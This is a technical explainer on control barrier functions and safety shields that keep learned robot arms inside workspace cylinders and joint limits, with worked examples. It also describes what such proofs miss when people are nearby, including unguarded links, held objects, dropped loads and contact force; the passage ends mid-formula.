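# Control barrier functions and workspace limits for learned robot arms working near people

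## Robot arms near people, learned controllers and the shield between them

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and a gripper or other tool at the free end. For most of their history, industrial arms repeated fixed motions behind fences. Manufacturers now also sell arms for work beside people, and researchers increasingly control them with neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations.

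Such a network can issue a command that nobody foresaw. A common precaution is to put a small program between the network and the motors. The program checks whether each command would take the arm outside a region the designer permits, and changes any command that would. This program is a *shield*, which many papers call a safety filter. The controller whose commands it checks is the *nominal controller*, and the set of permitted robot states is the *safe set*. The permitted region can be as simple as an upright cylinder around the robot's base.

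A shield is useful because it lets a designer prove, without understanding the network, that under stated conditions an arm that starts inside the region stays inside it. How well this protects a person standing next to the arm is harder to determine and depends on details of the arm, the network and the shield.

### Joints, tool point and Jacobian

Much of the research uses a seven-joint arm from the German company Franka Robotics. Its seven joint angles, written together as q, determine the position of every link. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* suggests limiting the joint at the base to 2.35 radians (about 135 degrees) either way, with a top speed of 2 radians per second. The fourth joint runs only from −2.77 to −0.42 radians. A finer rule on the same page lowers the permitted speed as a joint nears the end of its range. The speed falls with the square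 root of the distance left, because stopping distance at constant deceleration grows with the square of speed.

Tasks usually concern the tool point, a spot between the gripper's fingers. The link between joint speeds and tool speed is a matrix, the Jacobian J(q):

tool velocity = J(q) × joint speeds

Lynch and Park explain in *Modern Robotics* that each column of the Jacobian matrix is the velocity of the tool when one joint turns at unit speed and the others stay still. In an arm that moves in a plane, with links of 0.4 and 0.3 metres and the elbow at a right angle, turning the shoulder at one radian per second moves the tool at 0.5 metres per second. Turning the elbow at the same rate moves it at 0.3 metres per second in a different direction. When the arm is straight, both columns point sideways, so no combination of joint speeds moves the tool outward. Close to such a posture, called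 a singularity, a modest tool speed can require joint speeds beyond what the motors deliver.

A shield needs the Jacobian because the permitted region is defined in ordinary space, while the motors turn joints. Each point on the arm has its own Jacobian, and the elbow can leave a permitted cylinder while the tool point stays inside. Textbook examples tend to leave this out. In *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, Yu keeps a two-link arm out of a half-sphere but considers only the tool point, and says this is to simplify the problem.

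### What a learned controller puts out

Many of the learned controllers in recent work are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. Developers build them by adding robot motion as an output to a network that already handles images and text. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) outlines their development. The RT series encoded actions as tokens, much like words. OpenVLA produces such tokens one at a time, its successor OpenVLA-OFT produces them in parallel, and the π series generates actions by diffusion. A shield does not depend on these differences because it works on the motion commands the model outputs.

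The numbers in a command mean different things in different systems, and a shield that adds an increment to the wrong starting pose will check the wrong position. In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a system for a Franka arm in additive manufacturing, each command has seven numbers: three for a small shift of the tool, three for a small rotation and one for the gripper. *One View, One Action* (2026) uses the same kind of increments on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, but on a real Franka arm it encodes each target relative to the tool's pose at the start of the current batch of commands. *Rho* (2026) accepts joint or tool commands, as increments or as absolute targets. Learned controllers less often output motor torques directly. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the methods they surveyed mostly output references for pose, force or stiffness and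 leave torque to a conventional controller.

VLA models also set the arm's actions in advance. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, studied π0.5, which predicts a "chunk" of future actions from one set of images. In their simulations, which ran at 25 or 30 actions per second, chunks covering about one second worked best. A separate setting determines how much of a chunk the robot carries out before the model receives a new image. *Flex-π* (2026) runs all 32 steps on its real robot before predicting again. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than a metre in one second, so a chunk can be out of date before the arm finishes it.

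Timing alone can change how often a learned policy succeeds. When Li and colleagues raised the action rate from 20 to 30 per second on a fast conveyor belt, one execution method's success rate rose from 13 to 93 per cent. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing a policy at one rate is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at another, or behind a shield that slows it down.

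### Why testing cannot replace the shield

One might hope to do without a shield by testing the network thoroughly. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact statistical bound on a failure probability given the number of failures in N test episodes. If no episode fails, the one-sided 95 per cent bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N for large N.

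A controller that completes fifteen trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent. Lowering that upper bound below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed. Robot laboratories rarely run that many. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes evaluation of generalist policies as restricted to a small number of hardware runs.

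The bound covers only episodes drawn from the same distribution as the tests, a more serious limitation that more trials would not fix. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives a certificate for the next task drawn from the distribution that supplied the test tasks. In manipulation, such a distribution might include the objects, lighting, background, table texture and starting poses, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). A colleague reaching across the table is outside the distribution unless the tests included this. Engineers call it *distribution shift* when a policy encounters situations unlike its training data, and a shield can itself cause this by moving the arm somewhere not covered by the demonstrations.

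Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a system may fail every time in some unlikely condition and still pass as statistically safe. With a shield, the designer instead states the conditions and derives what follows from them for every command the network could issue.

### One command, from policy to motor

Suppose a policy issues 25 commands per second, and the current one is to move one centimetre outward and one centimetre to the side with the gripper closed. The tool point is half a centimetre inside the wall of a cylinder of radius 60 centimetres.

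In a system like *ChunkVLA-AM*, the network runs on a remote server and returns a chunk of commands. A local computer without a graphics processor unpacks the commands, converts the network's rescaled numbers back into physical units, smooths and clips them, and validates them before execution. The shield belongs here, after the policy and before the arm moves. It calculates the tool's position from the measured joint angles, then works out where the command would move the tool.

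The shield sends its command to the low-level controller, a conventional program that sets the motor torques so that the joints follow the command. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists five ways to command the arm: joint torques, joint positions, joint velocities, tool poses and tool velocities. All run at 1,000 cycles per second, and each cycle returns fresh joint measurements, so one policy command in the example spans 40 low-level cycles. If the shield runs only once per policy command, the arm goes unchecked for the cycles in between. A shield inside the fast loop can correct the arm every millisecond if its calculation finishes in time.

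### Clamping, stopping and the smallest sufficient change

What the shield does with the offending centimetre depends on its type.

A clamping shield replaces the target position with the nearest permitted one. Here the target lies about 60.5 centimetres from the axis, and the clamp pulls it back to 60. The clamp takes a line or two of code and does nothing until the target crosses the boundary. By then the tool is moving outward at its full speed of 25 centimetres per second and has half a centimetre to stop, so it must decelerate at about 6 metres per second squared. If the arm cannot brake that hard, it overshoots, even though every target it received was inside the cylinder.

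A stopping shield passes commands unchanged until one is unacceptable, then brings the arm to rest. Franka's own interface has a crude relative of this. According to Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications*, a motion aborts with an error if its first commanded joint position differs from the measured one. For a wall in space, an abort at the wall comes too late. Hsu and colleagues describe a better arrangement, model predictive shielding:

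- At every cycle the program simulates the policy's next command followed by a braking manoeuvre.
- If the simulated arm comes to rest inside the region, the command goes through.
- If it does not, the arm brakes at once, with the manoeuvre that the program verified one cycle earlier.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this scheme with two related ones that also keep a fallback ready. Stopping the robot ends its harmless sideways motion along with the outward motion. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a shield that switches abruptly can make the robot chatter at the boundary when the policy keeps commanding motion past it.

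The remaining type looks for the command closest to the nominal one that still satisfies the safety condition. With a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the robot's state that is at least zero inside the safe set, the condition limits how fast h may fall as the arm nears the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the search as a small optimisation problem, the CBF-QP (QP for quadratic program):

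minimise ½‖u − u_nominal‖² over commands u that satisfy the barrier condition.

Suppose the condition caps outward speed at 2.5 centimetres per second this close to the wall. The shield cuts the outward part of the command from ten millimetres to one and leaves the ten millimetres of sideways motion unchanged, so the arm slides along the wall. The arm doesn't need to brake hard because the shield had already begun to slow its outward motion further from the wall.

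The smallest change in joint speeds is generally a different command from the smallest change in tool velocity. Neither measure takes the task into account, so a change that is small by either one can still make the arm fail. A shift of nine millimetres can make it knock over a cup instead of grasping it.

### Keeping the robot in, and keeping it away

"Workspace cylinder" is a descriptive name for one convenient shape. Papers also use boxes, spheres, capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and ellipsoids, and the documentation that ROS, an open-source robotics project, hosts for Franka's software includes a box-shaped virtual wall. The choice of shape matters less than which side of it the robot must stay on. For a tool at horizontal position p and a cylinder whose axis passes through c, the two cases are:

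| Region | Function h, which must stay at or above zero |
|---|---|
| Workspace cylinder of radius R (stay in) | R² − ‖p − c‖² |
| Keep-out cylinder of radius r (stay away) | ‖p − c‖² − r² |

*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the keep-out form to steer a wheeled robot around an obstacle, and assumes that the obstacle's position is known. The formulas for a workspace cylinder and a keep-out cylinder differ by little more than a sign, but enforcing them requires very different information. A workspace cylinder is fixed, so joint sensors are enough to enforce it. A keep-out cylinder around a person moves with them, so the shield needs a camera or scanner, an estimate of where the person is and some assumption about where they will go next. The person can also walk into a stationary robot.

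A workspace cylinder restricts where contact can happen, which helps if people stay outside it, but it doesn't protect a hand inside it because it doesn't limit how hard the contact would be. Zhang and colleagues point out that in tasks that involve touch, a position command into a stiff surface can produce large forces, so position limits alone cannot ensure safety.

### Where the idea comes from

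Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo gave conditions under which a system that starts in a set never leaves it, a property control engineers now call *forward invariance*. If the set consists of the states where a function h is at least zero, h must not be decreasing at any point on the boundary. Mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s, researchers trying to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching arrived at it again through *barrier certificates*, functions that prove an already designed system never reaches its unsafe states.

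A control barrier function turns the certificate into a rule for choosing commands. An early version required that h never decrease, which would stop an arm in the middle of its workspace from moving towards any wall. The modern version lets h decrease, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks to zero at the boundary. Ames and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on the set, if a controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, a control barrier function exists for that set, so the relaxed rule excludes no such set.

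Computer scientists developed a similar device from program verification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied an earlier proposal by Bloem and others to agents that learn by trial and error. They built the shield from a logical specification and a coarse model of the environment. It sits either before the learner and supplies a list of safe actions, or after the learner and replaces unsafe choices. Its guarantee does not depend on how the learner works inside, which makes shields appealing for VLA models. An arm's shield normally sits after the policy, because the policy outputs continuous numbers rather than picking from a list.

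Separating the learned controller from the shield has a drawback when the shield is active during training, because the resulting policy is safe only while the shield works. Guerrier and colleagues trained a policy behind a barrier filter and then switched the filter off. The robot still headed for its goal but drove through the obstacle because it had never had to learn to avoid it.

A proof can show what follows from a model of the arm, and a test on a real arm can show whether that model is still accurate with actual motors and sensors. Simulations can measure how often a shielded policy breaks its limits and how much of its task it still completes. Tests with people can show how the system responds to movements that nobody programmed. A certificate or contact measurement can show how a particular machine stops or strikes under specified conditions. Accident records can show which injuries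 have happened, but seldom over how many hours of work.

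## The proof: how a barrier keeps the arm inside a cylinder and within its joint limits

In the last example, a tool half a centimetre from the wall could move outward at no more than 2.5 centimetres per second. That limit comes from a rule that sets the tool's maximum outward speed based on its distance from the wall. A few lines of calculus show that a tool that stays within this limit never crosses the wall.

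### The safe set and the barrier condition

The argument starts from a model of how commands move the robot. Ames and colleagues write it as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, the dot marks a rate of change and u is the command. f(x) describes how the system moves without a command, and g(x) describes how the command affects it. For an arm that accepts joint speeds, the state is the list of joint angles q and the model reduces to q̇ = u. The joints turn at the commanded speeds and stand still when the command is zero. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, call this a reduced-order model. It leaves out mass and torque, and they warn that it fails in fast motions.

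The safe set C contains the states x where h(x) ≥ 0. The theorem gives conditions under which C is forward invariant, meaning that no motion starting in C leaves it.

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function α must be zero at zero and strictly increasing, which mathematicians call a class-K function. An "extended" class-K function also accepts negative arguments, so that the condition still means something if the robot somehow gets outside. The simplest choice is a straight line, α(h) = γh, where γ is the barrier gain, in units of one per second. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) calls this the standard choice for arms under speed control. The condition becomes

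ḣ ≥ −γh

When h has halved, the permitted rate of fall has halved too.

### Why the condition prevents an exit

By Nagumo's theorem, the arm stays in the region where h ≥ 0 if ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Since h = 0 on the boundary, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh reduces to ḣ ≥ 0 there. The proof in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) is equally short. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) covers Nagumo's theorem and its rediscoveries for control engineers.

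The theorem has premises that the short proof passes over. In the 2019 version by Ames and colleagues, C is forward invariant if all of the following hold:

- The robot moves according to the model, and f and g are locally Lipschitz. This means that, near any given state, a small change in the state changes their values by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The function h is continuously differentiable, and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary.
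- At every state in a region D that contains C, at least one available command satisfies the barrier condition. This property makes h a control barrier function.
- The controller chooses such a command at every state in D, and its choice is Lipschitz continuous in the state.
- The motion starts in C.

The proof needs the gradient of h to be nonzero at the boundary. The 2016 paper did not state this premise, although its proof relied on Nagumo's theorem, which requires it. Suppose a designer describes the half-line x ≥ 0 by h = x³. At x = 0 the slope of h is zero, so ḣ is zero however fast the point is moving outward, and a check of ḣ at the boundary would accept any speed.

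The Lipschitz premise excludes a different failure by guaranteeing that each starting point leads to only one motion. Suppose instead that h falls at the rate √|h|, which is not Lipschitz at zero. The rate is zero at the boundary, so Nagumo's condition holds, and h can stay at zero. But h = −t²/4 satisfies the same equation from the same starting point, and it leaves the safe set.

With a linear α there is a second proof, which gives more information. Multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

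d/dt (e^(γt) h) = e^(γt) (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt)

If h starts above zero, it stays above zero, so the robot can keep approaching the boundary but never reaches it. The same inequality applies to a robot that starts outside, where h(0) is negative, and shows that the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary and the condition then drives it back.

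A learned policy may not satisfy the Lipschitz premise. *From Bundles to Backstepping* (2025) shows that a CBF-QP shield is locally Lipschitz if the nominal controller and α are. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions for a related quadratic program that also includes a performance goal. The output of a VLA model that sends a new command 25 times per second is not a smooth function of the joint angles, and it jumps at every update.

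The jumps in the nominal command do not invalidate the proof. The command is constant between updates, and therefore smooth, so the theorem applies to each interval. The arm ends each interval inside the safe set, so it starts the next one there. The second proof reaches the same conclusion because it requires only that a motion exists and satisfies the barrier condition at almost every moment.

### Barriers for the cylinder

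Place the origin on the cylinder's axis, with z pointing up. The tool point is at (x, y, z) and the cylinder has radius R. Three barriers describe it:

| Surface | Barrier | Resulting limit on tool velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | h = R² − x² − y² | 2(x·vx + y·vy) ≤ γ(R² − x² − y²) |
| Floor | h = z − z_min | vz ≥ −γ(z − z_min) |
| Ceiling | h = z_max − z | vz ≤ γ(z_max − z) |

Each limit comes from differentiating h and inserting the result in ḣ ≥ −γh. For the wall, ḣ = −2(x·vx + y·vy). The bracket equals the tool's distance r from the axis multiplied by its outward speed, so the wall condition amounts to

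outward speed ≤ γ(R² − r²) / 2r

Sideways speed does not appear in the condition. In the earlier example, R was 0.60 metres and r was 0.595 metres, so the cap of 2.5 centimetres per second corresponds to a gain of about 5 per second.

The gradient of the wall barrier is (−2x, −2y), which vanishes only on the axis. At the wall its length is 2R, so the gradient premise holds. A designer could instead use h = R − r, which describes the same cylinder but is not differentiable on the axis and permits slightly less speed for the same gain. Ten centimetres inside a wall of radius 0.80 metres, with a gain of 2, the squared form allows 0.214 metres per second and the plain distance 0.200, so a gain is hard to interpret without knowing which h it goes with.

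The safe set is the overlap of the three regions. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* states the theorem that a locally Lipschitz controller satisfying every barrier's condition keeps the robot in this overlap. For a speed-controlled arm inside a fixed region, zero speed satisfies all the conditions at once, so a suitable command always exists. There may be no suitable command if the model includes acceleration limits or the region moves.

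Designers usually place the barrier a little inside the physical surface. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does so for a wall and a ceiling, and tightens each condition to allow for joints that do not follow their commanded speeds exactly.

### The smallest correction

For the cylinder, the CBF-QP becomes:

minimise ½‖v − v_nom‖² over tool velocities v, subject to the wall, floor and ceiling limits.

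Each limit has the form a·v ≤ b. All velocities that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary, a half-space. If the nominal velocity already lies in all three half-spaces, the shield passes it unchanged. If it breaks one limit, the closest acceptable velocity is the foot of the perpendicular from v_nom to that boundary. Moving along the perpendicular means subtracting some multiple of a, and the requirement a·v = b fixes the multiple:

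v = v_nom − [(a·v_nom − b) / ‖a‖²] a

*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses the same projection for mobile robots. The calculation takes only a few multiplications and needs no optimisation software.

In this example, the cylinder has a radius of 0.80 metres and the gain is 2 per second. The tool is at (0.70, 0) metres, well away from the floor and ceiling, and the policy commands a velocity of (0.5, 0.2) metres per second.

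1. The barrier value is h = 0.80² − 0.70² = 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15.
2. The wall limit has a = (2x, 2y) = (1.4, 0) and b = γh = 0.30.
3. The nominal command gives a·v_nom = 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. This exceeds 0.30 by 0.40, so the shield must act.
4. The correction is (0.40 / 1.96) × (1.4, 0) = (0.286, 0).
5. The shield sends (0.214, 0.2).

Outward speed falls from 0.5 to 0.214 metres per second, and sideways speed stays at 0.2. A command of (0.2, 0.5) would have passed unchanged, because 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 is within the limit.

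The policy commanded motion at 22 degrees to the outward direction, but the tool moves at 43 degrees. If the policy keeps sending the same command, h decays exactly as 0.15e^(−2t). The tool is 1.3 centimetres from the wall after one second and less than 2 millimetres from it after two. It also slides along the wall until it is 22 degrees round from where it began. There the command points straight outward, and the tool nearly stops. It is then safe in the sense of the theorem, but it is stuck until the policy sends a different command.

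When a command breaks several limits, correcting it for one limit at a time can give the wrong answer. The procedure in the dual-barrier paper corrects the command for one limit and then checks the other. If the corrected command breaks the second limit, the program solves for both together, which takes two linear equations. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) examines a shortcut that corrects only for the limits the nominal command breaks, and identifies when it agrees with the full quadratic program. For the wall and floor, the shortcut works if the shield measures changes in tool velocity, because one correction is horizontal and the other vertical. If the shield measures changes in joint speeds, the corrections can interfere. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends the closed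 form to any number of barriers, assuming the program has a solution and the limits active at that solution are linearly independent.

### From tool velocity to joint speeds

The motors need joint speeds, so the shield substitutes v = J(q)q̇ into each limit. With p = (x, y) and J_xy for the two rows of the Jacobian that give horizontal velocity, the wall condition reads

2 pᵀ J_xy(q) q̇ ≤ γ(R² − x² − y²)

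This is again a half-space, now in joint speeds, with a = 2 J_xyᵀ p. The projection formula still applies if q̇ replaces v.

What changes is the meaning of "closest". Take an arm that moves in a horizontal plane, with its shoulder on the cylinder's axis and two links of 0.5 metres each. The tool is at (0.70, 0), as before, and the elbow is bent by about 91 degrees. The Jacobian is

J = [ 0, 0.357 ; 0.70, 0.35 ]

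with the shoulder's column first and the elbow's column second. The policy's (0.5, 0.2) metres per second requires −0.414 radians per second at the shoulder and 1.400 at the elbow. Turning the shoulder carries the tool round the axis without changing its distance from it, so the wall condition restricts only the elbow, to 0.600 radians per second.

A shield that makes the smallest change in joint speeds reduces the elbow speed to 0.600 radians per second and leaves the shoulder speed unchanged. The tool then moves at (0.214, −0.08). The barrier allows this outward speed, but the sideways motion has reversed. A shield that makes the smallest change in tool velocity also slows the shoulder, to −0.014 radians per second, and the tool moves at (0.214, 0.2).

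| | Shoulder (rad/s) | Elbow (rad/s) | Tool velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal command | −0.414 | 1.400 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Smallest change in joint speeds | −0.414 | 0.600 | (0.214, −0.08) |
| Smallest change in tool velocity | −0.014 | 0.600 | (0.214, 0.2) |

Both shields satisfy the barrier condition, so the theorem applies to both. But one of them sends the tool right when the policy was moving it left towards a cup.

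Morton and Pavone call the first kind of shield task-inconsistent. They also describe the opposite fault, in which a shield measures only tool velocity. An arm with seven joints can move its elbow while the tool stays still, and such a shield leaves this motion uncontrolled. Their quadratic program therefore penalises both the change in tool velocity and the change in joint motion that does not affect the tool. The barrier conditions stay the same.

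So far the barriers protect a single point. To keep the whole arm inside, the designer can cover it with spheres and give each sphere its own barriers and its own Jacobian. For a sphere of radius s centred at (x, y), the wall barrier becomes

h = (R − s)² − x² − y²

Morton and Pavone covered a simulated Franka arm with 21 spheres and kept them in a box, which took six barriers per sphere, or 126 in all. Barriers for joint limits, collisions, singularities and the tool point brought their program to 168 conditions. Under speed control on a small desktop computer, it still averaged about 3,200 cycles per second, roughly three times the rate of Franka's own control loop. A cylinder needs only three barriers per sphere, or 63, so the number of barriers is not much of a problem for an arm of this size.

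### Joint limits

A joint with upper limit q_max has the barrier

h = q_max − q

Its derivative is ḣ = −q̇, and the barrier condition becomes

q̇ ≤ γ(q_max − q)

The lower limit works the same way and gives q̇ ≥ −γ(q − q_min). The gradient is −1 or +1 everywhere, so the gradient premise holds.

The fourth joint of a Franka arm, for example, has a suggested upper limit of −0.42 radians. At −0.52 it has 0.10 radians left. With a gain of 5 per second, the shield caps its speed towards the limit at 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 radians per second. If the policy keeps commanding a speed above the cap, the remaining range shrinks as 0.10e^(−5t), to 0.037 radians after 0.2 seconds and less than 0.001 radians after one second. The joint can move away from the limit as fast as the motor allows, until it is close enough to the lower limit for the shield to slow it.

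Each joint-limit barrier involves only one joint. If the shield enforces nothing else and measures change in joint speeds, the quadratic program splits into separate problems, each of which clips one joint's speed to an interval. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes such a shield, with a gain of 5, on the three joints that position the gripper. It runs inside the motor communication software at the servo loop's rate and adds almost no computing time.

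Adding the cylinder's wall to the same program couples the joints, so they can no longer be corrected independently. A correction that keeps the tool inside the wall and preserves its sideways motion can turn another joint towards its limit, even though the policy's command respected that limit. A shield should therefore solve for the cylinder and the joint limits together instead of one after the other.

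### Choosing the gain, and the plain clamp as a special case

Any positive gain gives forward invariance. Different gains do give very different motions. For the cylinder of radius 0.80 metres and a tool heading straight outward at 0.5 metres per second, the barrier formula gives:

| Gain γ (per second) | Speed cap 10 cm from the wall (m/s) | Distance from the wall where slowing begins (cm) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
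|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 36 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 5 | 5.3 |

A small gain makes the arm slow down early and gently, but it also slows the task. The tool takes 1.1 seconds to move from ten centimetres to one centimetre from the wall with a gain of 2, and 2.2 seconds with a gain of 1. At the commanded 0.5 metres per second, it would take 0.18 seconds. If a policy was trained on demonstrations without a shield, its training data probably has no examples of commands taking effect so slowly.

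With a large gain γ, the barrier doesn't change the policy's commands until the arm is close to a boundary, and the arm must then brake harder. The theorem sets no upper limit on γ because the model allows any amount of braking, but a real arm's motors do limit it. Morton and Pavone advise designers to start at 1 and raise the gain until fast motions bring the arm close to its speed or torque limits. They used 10 for every barrier in their simulations.

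A plain position clamp fits into the same picture. Suppose commands arrive every Δt seconds and the clamp replaces any joint target beyond q_max with q_max. The joint may then cover all of its remaining range in one step, so its speed limit is

q̇ ≤ (q_max − q) / Δt

A clamp is the joint-limit barrier with γ = 1/Δt, so at 25 commands per second its gain is 25. At the same rate, the gain of 5 in the example above would let each command use at most a fifth of the remaining range.

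In the idealised model, the clamp therefore also keeps the joint inside its range, and it is sufficient if the motors can be trusted completely. But it can require much harder braking than the barrier. When the tool is moving outward at 0.5 metres per second, a clamp on the cylinder can require a full stop within one 40-millisecond step, an average deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared. A barrier with a gain of 2 never requires more than 1.4 metres per second squared.

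A shield can avoid a clamp without slowing the robot throughout the region. In *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas object that the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) restricts the nominal controller everywhere, even where the arm is in no danger of leaving the safe set. Their shield leaves the nominal command unchanged while h exceeds a chosen threshold. Between that threshold and the boundary, it gradually blends the nominal command into a safe one, and it enforces ḣ ≥ 0 only at the boundary and beyond. Their h also subtracts the arm's kinetic energy, so a fast arm reaches the boundary of the safe set sooner than a slow one.

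With this layer, the designer knows in advance where the policy will have full control, but must also tune the layer's thickness. Shaw Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that a very thin layer makes the switch abrupt, which can cause problems when sensors are noisy or sampling is slow. The ordinary condition also leaves most of a cylinder's interior unrestricted at moderate speeds when the barrier gain is 5 or 10, so the objection is strongest when the gain is small.

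### The statement the proof supports

For the cylinder and the joint limits together, the theorem gives this:

*Suppose that the joints turn at exactly the speeds the shield sends, that the shield knows the joint angles exactly and updates its command continuously, and that this command is Lipschitz in the joint angles while the policy's command stays fixed. If the tool point starts inside the cylinder and every joint starts inside its range, then the tool point stays inside the cylinder and every joint stays inside its range for as long as the shield runs.*

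This guarantee does not depend on how good the policy is. The quadratic program uses the policy's command only as the point it measures distance from, so its solution satisfies the barrier conditions whatever the command is. A network with random weights gets the same guarantee as a well-trained one, provided its outputs are finite numbers.

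## What the proved statement leaves out when a person is present

If every premise of the theorem holds exactly, the tool point cannot reach someone outside the cylinder, but the theorem does not protect someone inside it. The proved statement has no variable that describes a person, so a tool pressed against a hand is in the safe set as long as the tool point is inside the wall.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) follows machinery-safety terminology and defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. Risk combines the severity of possible harm with its probability. The barrier function h measures only the tool's distance from a wall, not the severity or probability of harm.

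### The elbow and forearm

The planar arm in the earlier example has its shoulder on the cylinder's axis and links 0.5 metres long, so the elbow is always 0.5 metres from the axis. If a designer shrinks the cylinder to a radius of 0.40 metres to make room for a person, the elbow is ten centimetres outside the cylinder in every posture. The wall condition does not limit the shoulder's speed. If the shoulder turns at 2 radians per second, the elbow moves at one metre per second while h stays constant.

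Commercial safety functions can leave similar gaps. Universal Robots lets users define planes that its robot arms must not cross. According to the company's *Safety Planes*, these planes limit only the elbow and the user-defined spheres around the tool, with no guarantee for the rest of the arm. The elbow restriction is on by default, but users can switch it off.

In *Safety Barrier Functions and Multi-Camera Tracking for Human-Robot Shared Environment*, Ferraguti, Landi and colleagues (2019) give every link its own barrier, because a person can collide with any part of the arm. They measure the distance to the person from the midpoint of each link and subtract the link's radius. The end of a long link can therefore be closer to the person than the formula indicates, and for a 0.5-metre link the safety margin has to allow for up to 25 centimetres. Covering the arm with many small spheres,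 as Morton and Pavone did, avoids most of this error.

### Knives, hot cups and dropped loads

A gripped object extends the arm's reach, but the barrier doesn't account for it unless the designer includes it. Suppose the gripper holds a knife with its 20-centimetre blade pointing outward, and the tool point stops just inside the cylinder wall. Almost the whole blade is then outside the cylinder. If the gripper turns about the tool point at 2 radians per second, the tip of the blade moves at 0.4 metres per second, again with no change in h.

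*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a paper on caregiving robots, includes a cutting task in which the robot must stay at least ten centimetres from the person. If a shield measures that distance from the robot's links, a blade longer than that can reach the person while the constraint still holds. The size of the arm is a poor guide to the danger. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that even robots with a payload of three kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

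Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, add the object to the protected geometry once the gripper has closed on it. In simulation, doing this and guarding the whole arm reduced collisions. Their proof does not cover the moment of grasping, because the safe set changes then. If a tool 0.70 metres from the axis of a cylinder of radius 0.80 metres picks up a 20-centimetre rod that points outward, the rod's tip is at 0.90 metres, outside the wall before the arm has moved. The tip's barrier value is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. With a gain of 2 per second, the tip must immediately move inward at 0.19 metres per second. The guarantee in *VLPSA* (2026) likewise holds only if the volume around the object is clear of obstacles when the grasp begins.

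Limiting position is also not enough when the arm carries a hot drink. *ANNIE* (2025) classifies unsafe robot actions, and one of its examples is an arm that moves a cup of hot tea too fast near a person. A position barrier allows a fast or tilted cup anywhere inside the cylinder, so the designer has to limit speed and tilt separately.

The theorem no longer applies to a load once the gripper releases it. Zhen and colleagues' shield changes only the arm's motion and passes the policy's gripper command through unaltered, so a policy could open the gripper above someone's foot. Mechanical faults can also cause the gripper to drop a load. OSHA lists gripper failure among the sources of injury, and the manufacturer Doosan Robotics lists a poor grip and sudden power loss. A released load can also land outside the cylinder. If the tool is at the 0.80-metre wall, one metre above the floor, and moving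 horizontally along the wall at one metre per second, a load released there lands about 12 centimetres outside.

### Trapping and contact force

Suppose the cylinder's floor is one centimetre above a table, to keep the gripper from hitting the surface. A hand lying flat on the table is about three centimetres thick. The model behind the proof doesn't include the hand, so when the gripper touches it, the barrier still allows two centimetres of travel and, with a gain of 5, a descent at ten centimetres per second. On a real arm, the low-level controller may raise the motor torque to follow the command, which presses the hand against the table. A higher floor would prevent this, but the gripper could then no longer pick up flat objects.

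Stopping the arm may not free a trapped hand, because a stationary arm can keep pressing, so manufacturers limit force separately. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists a force limit for clamping situations alongside joint limits and safety planes.

In open space a person can recoil from a blow, which Pagliarani and colleagues count among the influences on severity, together with the shape of the contact and the part of the body. They propose a margin for contact force:

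ρ = 1 − F / F_max

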